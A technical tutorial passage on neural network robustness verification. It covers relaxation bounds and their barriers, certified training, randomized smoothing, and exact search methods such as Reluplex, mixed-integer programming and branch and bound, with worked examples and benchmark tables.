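The multi-neuron bound equals the true minimum. With c = 3.5, the triangle relaxation proves robustness but interval bounds do not. The interval and triangle bounds are negative for both c = 2.5 and c = 1.5, although the network with c = 2.5 is robust and the one with c = 1.5 is not. A more negative bound is not a reliable sign of a counterexample either, because the interval bound for c = 2.5 equals the triangle bound for c = 1.5.

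### Testing the relaxation's worst point

A program can run the real network on an input where the relaxation's bound is lowest. For the small network, the linear bound c − 2 − x₁ is lowest along the whole edge x₁ = 1, which includes (1, 0). At (1, 0), both ReLUs receive an input of 1 and output 1, but the triangle relaxation allows each output to be as high as 1.5.

- With c = 2.5, the relaxed margin at (1, 0) is −0.5, but the network's margin is 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The point is a spurious counterexample, because it fails in the relaxation but not in the network.
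- With c = 1.5, the relaxed margin is −1.5 and the network's margin is −0.5. The point is a genuine counterexample.

Finding and checking a candidate counterexample takes little extra computation. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the coefficients of the linear bound w · x + b to find the point that minimizes it. Each input takes the lowest value in its range if its coefficient is zero or positive, and the highest if its coefficient is negative. Running the real network once on that point then shows whether the counterexample is genuine or spurious.

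A spurious point does not prove that the network is robust, because a different input may fail. Adding a slope to the cancelling network above gives an example:

h(x) = 0.1 − 0.2x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

The triangle relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately, and its lowest margin is −0.4, at x = 0. The network's real margin there is 0.1, so x = 0 is not a counterexample. But the real margin at x = 1 is −0.1, so x = 1 is a counterexample, and a tool that tested only the relaxation's worst point would miss it.

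Abstraction refinement uses spurious points to improve the relaxation. In Li and colleagues' version, the program computes a bound for part of the problem and stops working on that part if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it tests the worst point and returns it if it is a genuine counterexample. If the point is spurious, the program uses it to choose an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into cases where that ReLU is on or off, and tries again.

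Their method chooses which ReLU to split by its error at the spurious point, and this may not be the ReLU with the widest input range. In their example, neuron A has inputs between −2 and 18 and neuron B between −4 and 4. At the spurious point, A's input is 8, where the triangle's upper side is 1 above the true ReLU, and B's input is 0, where it is 2 above. If both neurons affect the margin equally, splitting B removes twice as much error there as splitting A, although a simple rule based on range would split A first.

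Two special cases come closer to giving counterexamples directly. If the bounds show that every ReLU is stable in the region, the network is linear there, so the linear bound is exact and its worst point is a true worst-case input. The second case is classifiers that take the sign of a polynomial of degree 1 or 2. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives efficient algorithms for these that either prove there is no adversarial example within distance δ or return one within distance γδ. For degree 1, γ = 1, so the answer is exact. For degree 2 with n inputs, γ grows in proportion to √(log n), so the returned point may lie outside the original region, in which case it is not a counterexample to the original query.

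### The convex relaxation barrier

Better relaxations reduce the number of undecided cases, but several theorems limit how much they can help. Salman and colleagues studied methods that relax each activation function separately, using only the range of its input. For ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle. Many tools instead work with the dual problem, a related optimisation problem in which every trial solution gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, given the same input ranges, these dual methods cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, even when they start from the dual of the unrelaxed problem. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Similar limits hold for sigmoid, tanh and several other functions.

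These theorems do not show how much the barrier matters in practice. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved the full triangle relaxation for a range of networks, using more than 22 CPU-years of computation. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of test digits, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact search ran for at most an hour per problem, so in two cases it gave only a range for the true failure rate.

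| Training method and ε | Error on unaltered digits | PGD attack succeeds | True failure rate, from exact search | Not proved robust by the triangle relaxation | Not proved robust by a faster linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On PGD attacks, 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On a linear bound, 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

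For the ordinary network, at least 12.9% of the digits were robust but could not be proved so with the triangle relaxation. Tightening the faster bound to the barrier closed only part of the gap between it and exact search. The theorem also applies to other networks, but the sizes of the gaps may not, since the networks tested are tiny by current standards.

The barrier depends on using only the range of each ReLU's input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still handles one ReLU at a time, but it avoids the barrier by using the individual inputs that feed into the ReLU. In the small network, x₁ ≤ 1 implies that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. The right-hand sides add to 2, which gives the exact bound c − 2 without any constraint that links the two ReLUs. Salman and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover semidefinite or multi-neuron relaxations.

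Mao and colleagues proved that a broader barrier remains even with the tightest possible convex relaxation of each whole layer and unlimited computing time. For any perturbation region with flat sides and more than one point, and for any chosen amount, they constructed a ReLU network on which the bound is too low by that amount.

The idea behind their proof works with a single input x between −1 and 1. A first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). Later layers compute

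2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − ½|

which is never below T on this path. But a convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains their midpoint, (1, ½), where the expression is zero. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time has to pass this impossible point on to the later layers. If the network also subtracts T/2 from its output, its true minimum margin is T/2, yet the relaxation gives −T/2 or less.

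Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can be arbitrarily large, as well as the absolute error. The absolute error alone can be made large by multiplying a network's last weights by a large number. Handling several layers together does not solve the problem in general. If the relaxation handles any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, they add dummy layers that copy their inputs until the two parts that matter are too far apart to be handled together. Their absolute-error result extends to sigmoid and tanh networks. They have also formalised the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

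| What the relaxation handles together | Limit on its precision |
|---|---|
| One ReLU and the range of its input | Never better than the triangle |
| One whole layer | Arbitrarily large error on some networks |
| Any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% | Arbitrarily large error on some networks |
| The entire network | Can be exact, but finding the relaxation is as hard as exact verification |

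The NP-hardness results already implied that no polynomial-time bound can be exact for every network unless P = NP. Mao and colleagues' theorem holds whether or not P = NP, and more computing time does not remove the limit it proves, because the error comes from the form of the relaxation.

There are two ways around this barrier. One is to rewrite the network so that it computes the same function but its layers suit the relaxation. Mao and colleagues prove that a suitable rewriting always exists, but their construction uses the exact minimum and maximum, the values that verification is meant to find. The second, practical way is to split the region into cases until the relaxation is precise enough in each. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2020) combines relaxations with case splitting in this way, so exact search can still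 use relaxations despite the barrier.

### Certified training

The barrier theorems show that a given relaxation works poorly on some networks. Certified training aims to avoid such networks by training one on which the relaxation works well.

Gowal and colleagues do it with interval bounds. At each training step, they compute a pessimistic set of scores ẑ, in which the correct class receives its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The loss combines the ordinary scores z with the pessimistic ones:

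L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss and y is the correct class. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowers κ and raises ε. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the bound as well as the predictions.

Changing the small network's weights can make the loose interval bound exact. If the margin becomes c − 2 ReLU(x₁), its minimum is still c − 2, at x₁ = 1, but the interval bound rises from c − 4 to c − 2. In the original network, x₂ entered the two ReLUs with opposite signs, which interval arithmetic could not take into account. The new margin avoids this problem, but it no longer depends on x₂. Mao and colleagues cite a related result that interval bounds are good only if the signs of a network's weights satisfy strong restrictions. Such restrictions can make it harder to fit the data.

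In practice, training with interval bounds usually produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) discusses a likely explanation from earlier research: tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise.

Newer methods make the interval loss less strict by combining it with adversarial examples. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the main ones. SABR finds an adversarial input with PGD and computes interval bounds only on a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on a PGD example. Melis and colleagues replace the PGD loss with one that trains the network to imitate another, adversarially trained network. These mixed losses can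 be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not prove that the network is robust, and a sound verifier is still needed after training.

When Salman and colleagues trained networks on a linear bound, the share of digits that the triangle relaxation could not verify as robust came within 2.8 percentage points of the true failure rate. But this training made the networks less accurate on unaltered digits. The network trained for ε = 0.1 misclassified 4.09% of them, twice as many as the ordinarily trained network, and the error rose to 15.72% for ε = 0.2 and 39.22% for ε = 0.3.

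Later methods have improved this trade-off, and some of the apparent loss of ordinary accuracy came from poor tuning. Kaulen and colleagues chose the training settings for CROWN-IBP, an older method, more carefully and raised its ordinary accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 6 percentage points over the best published results. But they found little progress at larger radii since interval training began. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they searched at ε = 8/255 for networks with at least 40% ordinary accuracy and 25% certified accuracy. Ordinary training can exceed 95% accuracy on the same dataset.

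It is unclear how much of the remaining disadvantage is unavoidable. Mao and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any continuous piecewise linear function and any error tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds are correct to within that tolerance. So if an accurate and robust classifier of this kind exists and leaves some room in its margins, a network that interval bounds can certify also exists. The theorem does not guarantee that this network is small enough to use or that training can find it.

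### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is another way to certify robustness without exact search, but it certifies a modified classifier. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if the most common answer has a probability of at least p > ½, it cannot change for any input within a Euclidean distance of

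R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. The method never looks inside the network, so it also works for networks that are too large for other verifiers.

The certificate is probabilistic because a program can only estimate p by sampling. It uses a deliberately low estimate that has only a small probability, such as 0.1%, of exceeding p. The guarantee also does not apply to the original network, which may have counterexamples well inside the certified radius.

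Randomized smoothing fails to certify an input when the sampled answers are too divided or the samples too few. The original network may have misclassified some of the noisy copies, often at a distance much greater than R from the input, but these errors do not show that the smoothed classifier fails on those copies. Randomized smoothing therefore does not return a counterexample either.

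## How does an exact search find a counterexample?

An exact search looks for values that meet every condition a counterexample must satisfy. For a ReLU network, these conditions are linear except for the ReLUs, so the hard part is working out which ReLUs are on and which are off. Reluplex, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound do this in different ways.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. Simplex starts by giving the variables values that satisfy all the equations, but some values may lie outside their allowed ranges. At each step, the algorithm moves one of these variables back into range and adjusts others to keep the equations true. This may push another variable out of range, which a later step corrects. If a variable is out of range and no other variable has room to move in a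 direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, an input z and an output y, and temporarily lets y differ from max(0, z). It first brings every variable into range. Then it picks a ReLU where y still differs from max(0, z) and changes either z or y so that y = max(0, z).

In the small network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. A counterexample for c = 1.5 needs y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.5. One possible run goes like this:

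| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | y₁ | z₂ | y₂ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y₁ + y₂ is below 1.5 |
| Raise y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | First ReLU |
| Raise z₁ to match, using x₁ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | x₁ is above 1; second ReLU |
| Return x₁ to 1 and raise x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Second ReLU |
| Raise y₂ to match z₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |

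The last row meets every condition, so (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, with a margin of −0.5. The algorithm found it without splitting the problem into cases.

With c = 2.5, the two outputs would have to add up to 2.5, which is impossible. Repairs alone might then go on forever, each one breaking something else. Katz and colleagues' program therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the problem in two when the count reaches five. One copy requires z ≥ 0 and y = z, and the other requires z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Once the program has split on both ReLUs, only linear problems remain, and simplex finds that none has a solution.

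The same rule guarantees that Reluplex finishes on any ReLU network. Each split removes one ReLU from the problem, so only finitely many purely linear problems can arise. Simplex always finishes on those if it uses a suitable rule for choosing its steps.

In practice the program needs far fewer splits. Narrowing the variables' ranges often leaves a ReLU with only one possible state, on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. The program also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but was caused by the fifth, the program can undo the last three at once.

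### What Reluplex found in the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks, which together took up less than 3 MB, were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. Each network scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

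Most of the ten properties cover much larger regions than a small ball around one input. Each time below is the total for all the networks in its row.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Proof for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 109.6 hours for the proofs |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Counterexample for 35 networks, proof for 1 | 22.9 hours for the counterexamples |
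| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proof for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone follows: never "clear of conflict" | Proof for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proof for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proof for 1 network | 50.1 hours |
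| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout for 1 network | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network | 11.1 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proof for 1 network | 27.7 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proof for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

After 116,697 splits, Reluplex found a counterexample to property 8, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Reluplex also found an explicit input violating property 2 for each of the 35 networks, but this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away.

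Another Reluplex experiment tested ordinary local robustness on one network, using five inputs and five radii. Around one input, Reluplex found counterexamples at radii of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 in 24 to 239 seconds, but it took 609 seconds to prove robustness at 0.025. Around another input, the proof took six seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger region usually leaves more ReLUs unstable, which makes a proof slower, but a search for a counterexample can stop as soon as it finds one.

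The Reluplex paper also compares Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simpler queries, all of which have solutions. Reluplex solved every one, taking at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. It timed out whenever it had to split cases, which may be partly due to how the ReLUs were encoded.

### Mixed-integer programming

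A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, Tjeng and colleagues add one extra variable, a:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and the first makes z at least zero, so the ReLU is on. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second makes z at most zero, so the ReLU is off. Stable ReLUs need no extra variable. The solver minimises the margin subject to these constraints, and the values of x₁, x₂, … in its solution are the worst-case input.

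The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the constraints into the triangle relaxation. If the solution has a fractional a, the solver makes two copies of the problem, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and continues with each.

The choice of l and u greatly affects the solver's speed. Katz and colleagues' encoding for Gurobi used a single very large constant M instead of actual bounds. In the small network, M = 1,000 gives a relaxed bound of c − 1,001 rather than c − 3, so the bound barely helps the solver until it has fixed the whole-number variables.

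Tjeng and colleagues first calculate bounds for every ReLU, using fast interval arithmetic and turning to slower linear programs only for ReLUs that still look unstable. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.1, verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on the bounds. When they used bounds valid for every possible image, not just for the small region around the one under test, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of cases the solver explored rose from about 2 to 650. With all their improvements, the verifier found the nearest counterexample 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

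### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, a general way to minimise a function by cases. The program keeps a list of unresolved cases, which at first contains only the whole perturbation region. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and use a relaxation to calculate a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, discard the case, because it contains no counterexample.
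2. Otherwise, run the real network on some input in the case, such as the relaxation's worst point. The resulting margin is an upper bound on the minimum. If it is zero or less, return the input and stop.
3. If neither test settles the case, split it in two and add both parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the network is robust. To find the minimum margin itself, the program can keep the lowest real margin found so far, discard every case whose lower bound exceeds it, and stop when the overall lower and upper bounds are nearly equal.

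The small network with c = 2.5 needs five cases, or nodes, when the program uses the triangle relaxation:

| Node | Case | Lower bound | Relaxation's worst point | Real margin there | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole square | −0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Split on x₁ + x₂ |
| 2 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | – | – | Discard |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | Split on x₁ − x₂ |
| 4 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | – | – | Discard |
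| 5 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | – | – | Discard |

In node 2, the first ReLU is off and the second outputs at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. In node 3, the first ReLU is on, but the bound doesn't improve. At (1, 1), the second ReLU's input and true output are both 0, but the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1. Splitting on that ReLU removes the error and leaves two linear cases.

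With c = 1.5, the search ends at node 1 because the relaxation's worst point, (1, 0), is a real counterexample. The program returns it without any splitting.

A program can also split the region by cutting an input's range in half. Bunel and colleagues note that this makes it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer, whereas fixing a ReLU may not improve the bounds in earlier layers. They found input splitting very effective for small networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks. But an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so halving one pixel's range usually changes little. For image networks they developed BaBSR, a rule that quickly estimates how much each ReLU split would raise the lower bound and chooses the most promising one.

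### When the search is certain to finish

Branch and bound that splits on ReLUs always finishes, for the same reason as Reluplex. Splitting only the inputs may never finish when the minimum margin is exactly zero. Suppose c = 2 in the small network and a tie counts as robust, as in Tjeng and colleagues' definition. The network is then robust, but the triangle relaxation never proves it, however finely the square is cut into boxes. Some box always contains the corner (1, 1), and x₁ − x₂ takes both signs within it no matter how small the box is. The second ReLU is therefore unstable there, and the bound stays slightly below zero.

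Even when ties count as failures, repeatedly halving the input interval can miss a counterexample. For x between 0 and 1, the margin ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) is zero only at x = ⅓. A program that keeps halving the interval and testing the endpoints will never test ⅓, because every endpoint is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. It can't prove robustness either, since ⅓ is a counterexample. Splitting on the first ReLU finds it immediately. When 3x − 1 ≥ 0, the margin is 3x − 1, and a linear program finds its minimum of zero at x = ⅓.

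When the minimum is close to zero but not zero, splitting the inputs finishes but may need a very large number of boxes. For the small network, ReLU splitting needs only five nodes for every c above 2 and up to 3.

Splitting a neuron's input range in a sigmoid or tanh network leaves shorter curves rather than straight lines, so Bunel and colleagues exclude these networks from their method. Branch and bound can still handle them with suitable relaxations, but "complete" then means only that the search finishes except possibly at an exact tie, or that it finishes if the user accepts a small tolerance, as in δ-decidability.

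### Faster bounds for each case

Linear programming solvers mostly run on ordinary processors. Linear bound propagation can process many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU), but its basic version ignores the conditions that splitting adds.

The search can get stuck if it minimises the margin over the whole input range instead of only the inputs that fit the current case. For example, the margin 0.5 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) always equals 0.5, but a program that treats the two ReLUs separately may reach a case where the first is on and the second is off. Only x = 0 fits that case, and the margin formula there is 0.5 − x. Minimising this formula over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives −0.5 at x = 1, which lies outside the case. No ReLUs remain to split, so the program cannot continue.

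*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem by adding each split condition to the bound with an adjustable weight β ≥ 0. In the example, the second ReLU is off only if x ≤ 0, so βx is never positive within the case and 0.5 − x + βx is still a valid lower bound. Choosing β = 1 raises the bound to 0.5 and proves the case. In a real network, the verifier searches for good weights by gradient ascent, and the bound remains valid even if the search stops early. On a set of CIFAR-10 problems, the verifier was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

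*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) also uses the linear bounds to shrink the input region. With c = 2.5, the small network's margin is at least 0.5 − x₁, so any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5, and the program can discard the rest of the square. The inputs to both ReLUs then range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. This raises the triangle bound from −0.5 to 0.1, which proves robustness without any splits.

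On real networks, clipping usually supplements splitting rather than replacing it. It reduced the number of cases by up to 96% in some problems. On one network, updating the bounds after clipping took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to recalculate them from the start.

### Learning from cases already proved

A proof for one case can help with others. If the program proves that no counterexample has ReLU 1 on and ReLU 2 off, it can record a conflict clause stating that every counterexample has ReLU 1 off or ReLU 2 on. In the mixed-integer encoding, this clause becomes the inequality a₁ ≤ a₂. This inequality is a cutting plane, a linear constraint that removes points from the relaxation without removing any counterexample. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives such constraints from the branch-and-bound search.

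A clause that mentions fewer ReLUs rules out more cases. *PICID* (2025) therefore examines the proof that a case is impossible and keeps only the splits that the proof used. If a case combines ten splits but the contradiction follows from two of them, a clause built from those two also rules out every other case that contains both.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses in later queries about the same network. Reuse is valid if the new input region lies within the old one and the conditions on the output are at least as strict. A developer searching for the largest safe radius can thus reuse clauses from a larger radius at a smaller one, but not the other way round.

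### Choosing where to split and what to check first

A poor early split can double the work that follows, so several recent methods choose which ReLU to split more carefully. Li and colleagues choose a ReLU by its error at the relaxation's spurious counterexample. They count only errors in the upper line of the triangle, because the verifier can already adjust the slope of the lower line. The table compares their method with BaBSR inside the same verifier, α,β-CROWN.

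| Network | Average number of splits: BaBSR → new method | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 → 8 | 9.80 → 7.07 s | 8.12 → 7.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 → 48,757 | 40.66 → 29.37 s | 3.93 → 3.61 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 → 52,884 | 25.18 → 30.90 s | 4.39 → 3.04 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 → 996 | 8.53 → 9.64 s | 0.62 → 0.62 s |

On the Wide network, the new method was at least as fast on 93% of problems, but a few hard ones needed so many more splits that it was slower on average. On the Deep network, it greatly reduced the number of splits but saved less than three seconds per problem, because most problems needed almost no splitting with either method.

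The choice of which ReLU to split also depends on an estimate of how strongly each one affects the margin. Li and colleagues take this estimate from the linear bound. When they used the real network's gradient instead, the average number of splits on the Deep network rose from 8 to more than 310,000. The real gradient gives no information about a ReLU that is off at the tested point, even if that ReLU matters elsewhere in the region.

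Lookahead branching tries out several splits before committing to one. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two levels of splitting for 10 to 15 candidate ReLUs, but only near the start of the search, where a good choice saves the most work. In Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, they score a split by how many other ReLUs it makes stable. If it stabilizes p ReLUs in one branch and q in the other, the score is pq/(p + q + 1). A split that stabilizes five in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine and one scores only 0.8, since the second branch would still be hard.

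In Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved problems on one benchmark from 30 to 47, but it made little difference on the larger MNIST networks. In α,β-CROWN, it cut the time for robust cases that needed branch and bound by about 15% to 24% on average, depending on the network. On easy problems, the simulations add time without helping. One easy problem took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

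The order in which a program visits cases matters most when a counterexample exists, because proving robustness requires settling every case regardless of order. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prioritize cases that have very negative lower bounds and cases that have been split many times. A negative bound after many splits is more likely to reflect a real counterexample, because less of the relaxation's error remains. Their program also occasionally visits less promising cases, in case the scores are misleading. At best, it was 15.2 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10.

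Other perturbation regions need other kinds of splits. If an attacker may change any five pixels of an MNIST image by any amount, there are about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels to consider. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds that cover many of these sets at once, and divides the sets into smaller groups when a bound fails to prove robustness. If a single set remains unresolved, a mixed-integer solver either proves it safe or returns an adversarial example. With five pixels, FocusBranch proved robustness for 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool.

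### Finding the nearest failure, or all of them

The methods so far stop at the first counterexample, which may lie anywhere in the region. GeoCert, an algorithm from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), looks for the nearest one. It starts in the linear piece that contains the original input and lists that piece's walls by distance from the input. It repeatedly takes the nearest wall off the list and adds the walls of the piece behind it. When the nearest wall is part of the boundary between two classes, the closest point on it is the nearest input where the classes tie. If the user stops the program early, the distance it has reached is still a proven safe radius.

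Exact reachability calculates every output the network can produce from the input region. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, represent the region as a polytope and pass it through the network. Whenever a ReLU can be on for one part of a polytope and off for another, the program cuts the polytope in two. The final polytopes together contain exactly the possible outputs.

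Because the network is linear on each piece, the program can also trace outputs back to inputs. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) stores the corners of each output polytope with the matching corners of its input region, and every cut divides both. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses this to find which possible outputs are unsafe, then traces them back to the set of all inputs that cause a violation.

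For the small network with c = 1.5, the failing inputs form three polygons:

- Where both ReLUs are on, the margin is 1.5 − 2x₁, so every point with x₁ ≥ 0.75 fails.
- Where only the first is on, the margin is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂. The failing points form a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75).
- Where only the second is on, the failing points form the mirror image of that triangle, with corners (0.5, −1), (1, −1) and (0.75, −0.75).

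Together they cover about 14% of the square. The nearest failing input to the centre is (0.75, 0).

Finding the complete answer takes more computation than finding a single counterexample because the program has to work through every piece. It also needs memory to store the corners, and even an uncut box with d inputs has 2ᵈ of them. The corner-based method is therefore best suited to regions in which only a few inputs vary.

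*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) avoids listing every piece by describing the sets with hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and binary variables much as the mixed-integer encoding does. To limit the number of binary variables, the method can represent exactly only the ReLUs with the largest triangles and relax the rest. The sets are then larger than the true ones, so an apparent violation may not be real. If the method uses enough binary variables to represent every unstable ReLU, the sets are exact, and an overlap with the unsafe region proves that a violation exists.

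## Does exact search find counterexamples that gradient attacks miss?

Exact search finds counterexamples that gradient attacks miss, but the number depends heavily on the attack. In one early experiment, exact search found up to 75% more than basic PGD among correctly classified images. In a later experiment with much stronger attacks, a search based on branch and bound added less than 1%. Both approaches usually fail on networks built to hide counterexamples.

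### Why a gradient attack can fail

In the small network with c = 1.5, PGD gets stuck if it starts where the gradient is zero, for example at (−0.5, 0), but a few random restarts almost always fix this.

A gradient that points the wrong way can be harder to overcome. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

h(x) = 0.6 + 0.4x − 22 ReLU(x − 0.95)

When x is below 0.95, the margin falls as x decreases, so PGD moves left and ends at x = −1, where the margin is still 0.2. The counterexample is at x = 1, where the margin is −0.1. PGD reaches it only if it starts above 0.95, which a random start does 2.5% of the time. A hundred restarts would succeed about 92% of the time. But if ten inputs each had to start in such a narrow range, a single start would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶.

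Exact search doesn't depend on a good starting point. In this example, the triangle relaxation gives the lower bound 0.05 − 0.15x, which is lowest at x = 1, and running the network there confirms that this point is a counterexample. The relaxation bounds the ReLU's output over the whole region, whereas the gradient describes the network only near one point.

### How many counterexamples PGD missed

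Tjeng and colleagues measured the difference by running PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The networks had between 400 and 107,496 ReLUs and had been trained to resist attacks, using either PGD examples or a bound from a linear or semidefinite relaxation. The verifier ran for up to 1,200 seconds on each problem.

The table gives the results as percentages of all test images, including those that the network misclassifies without any change. The "not proved robust" column counts both the images with a known counterexample and those on which the verifier ran out of time. The last column gives the best earlier upper bound on the failure rate.

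| Network | Trained on | ε | Error on unaltered images | PGD finds a failure | Exact search finds a failure | Exact search: not proved robust | Earlier upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 1.19 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 4.45 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 0.96 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 7.21 | – |
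| MNIST, two layers of 200 | PGD | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 9.74 | 15.41 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500 | Semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 34.77 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear bound | 0.3 | 11.16 | 19.70 | 24.12 | 24.19 | 41.98 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
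| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 48.98 | 62.49 |
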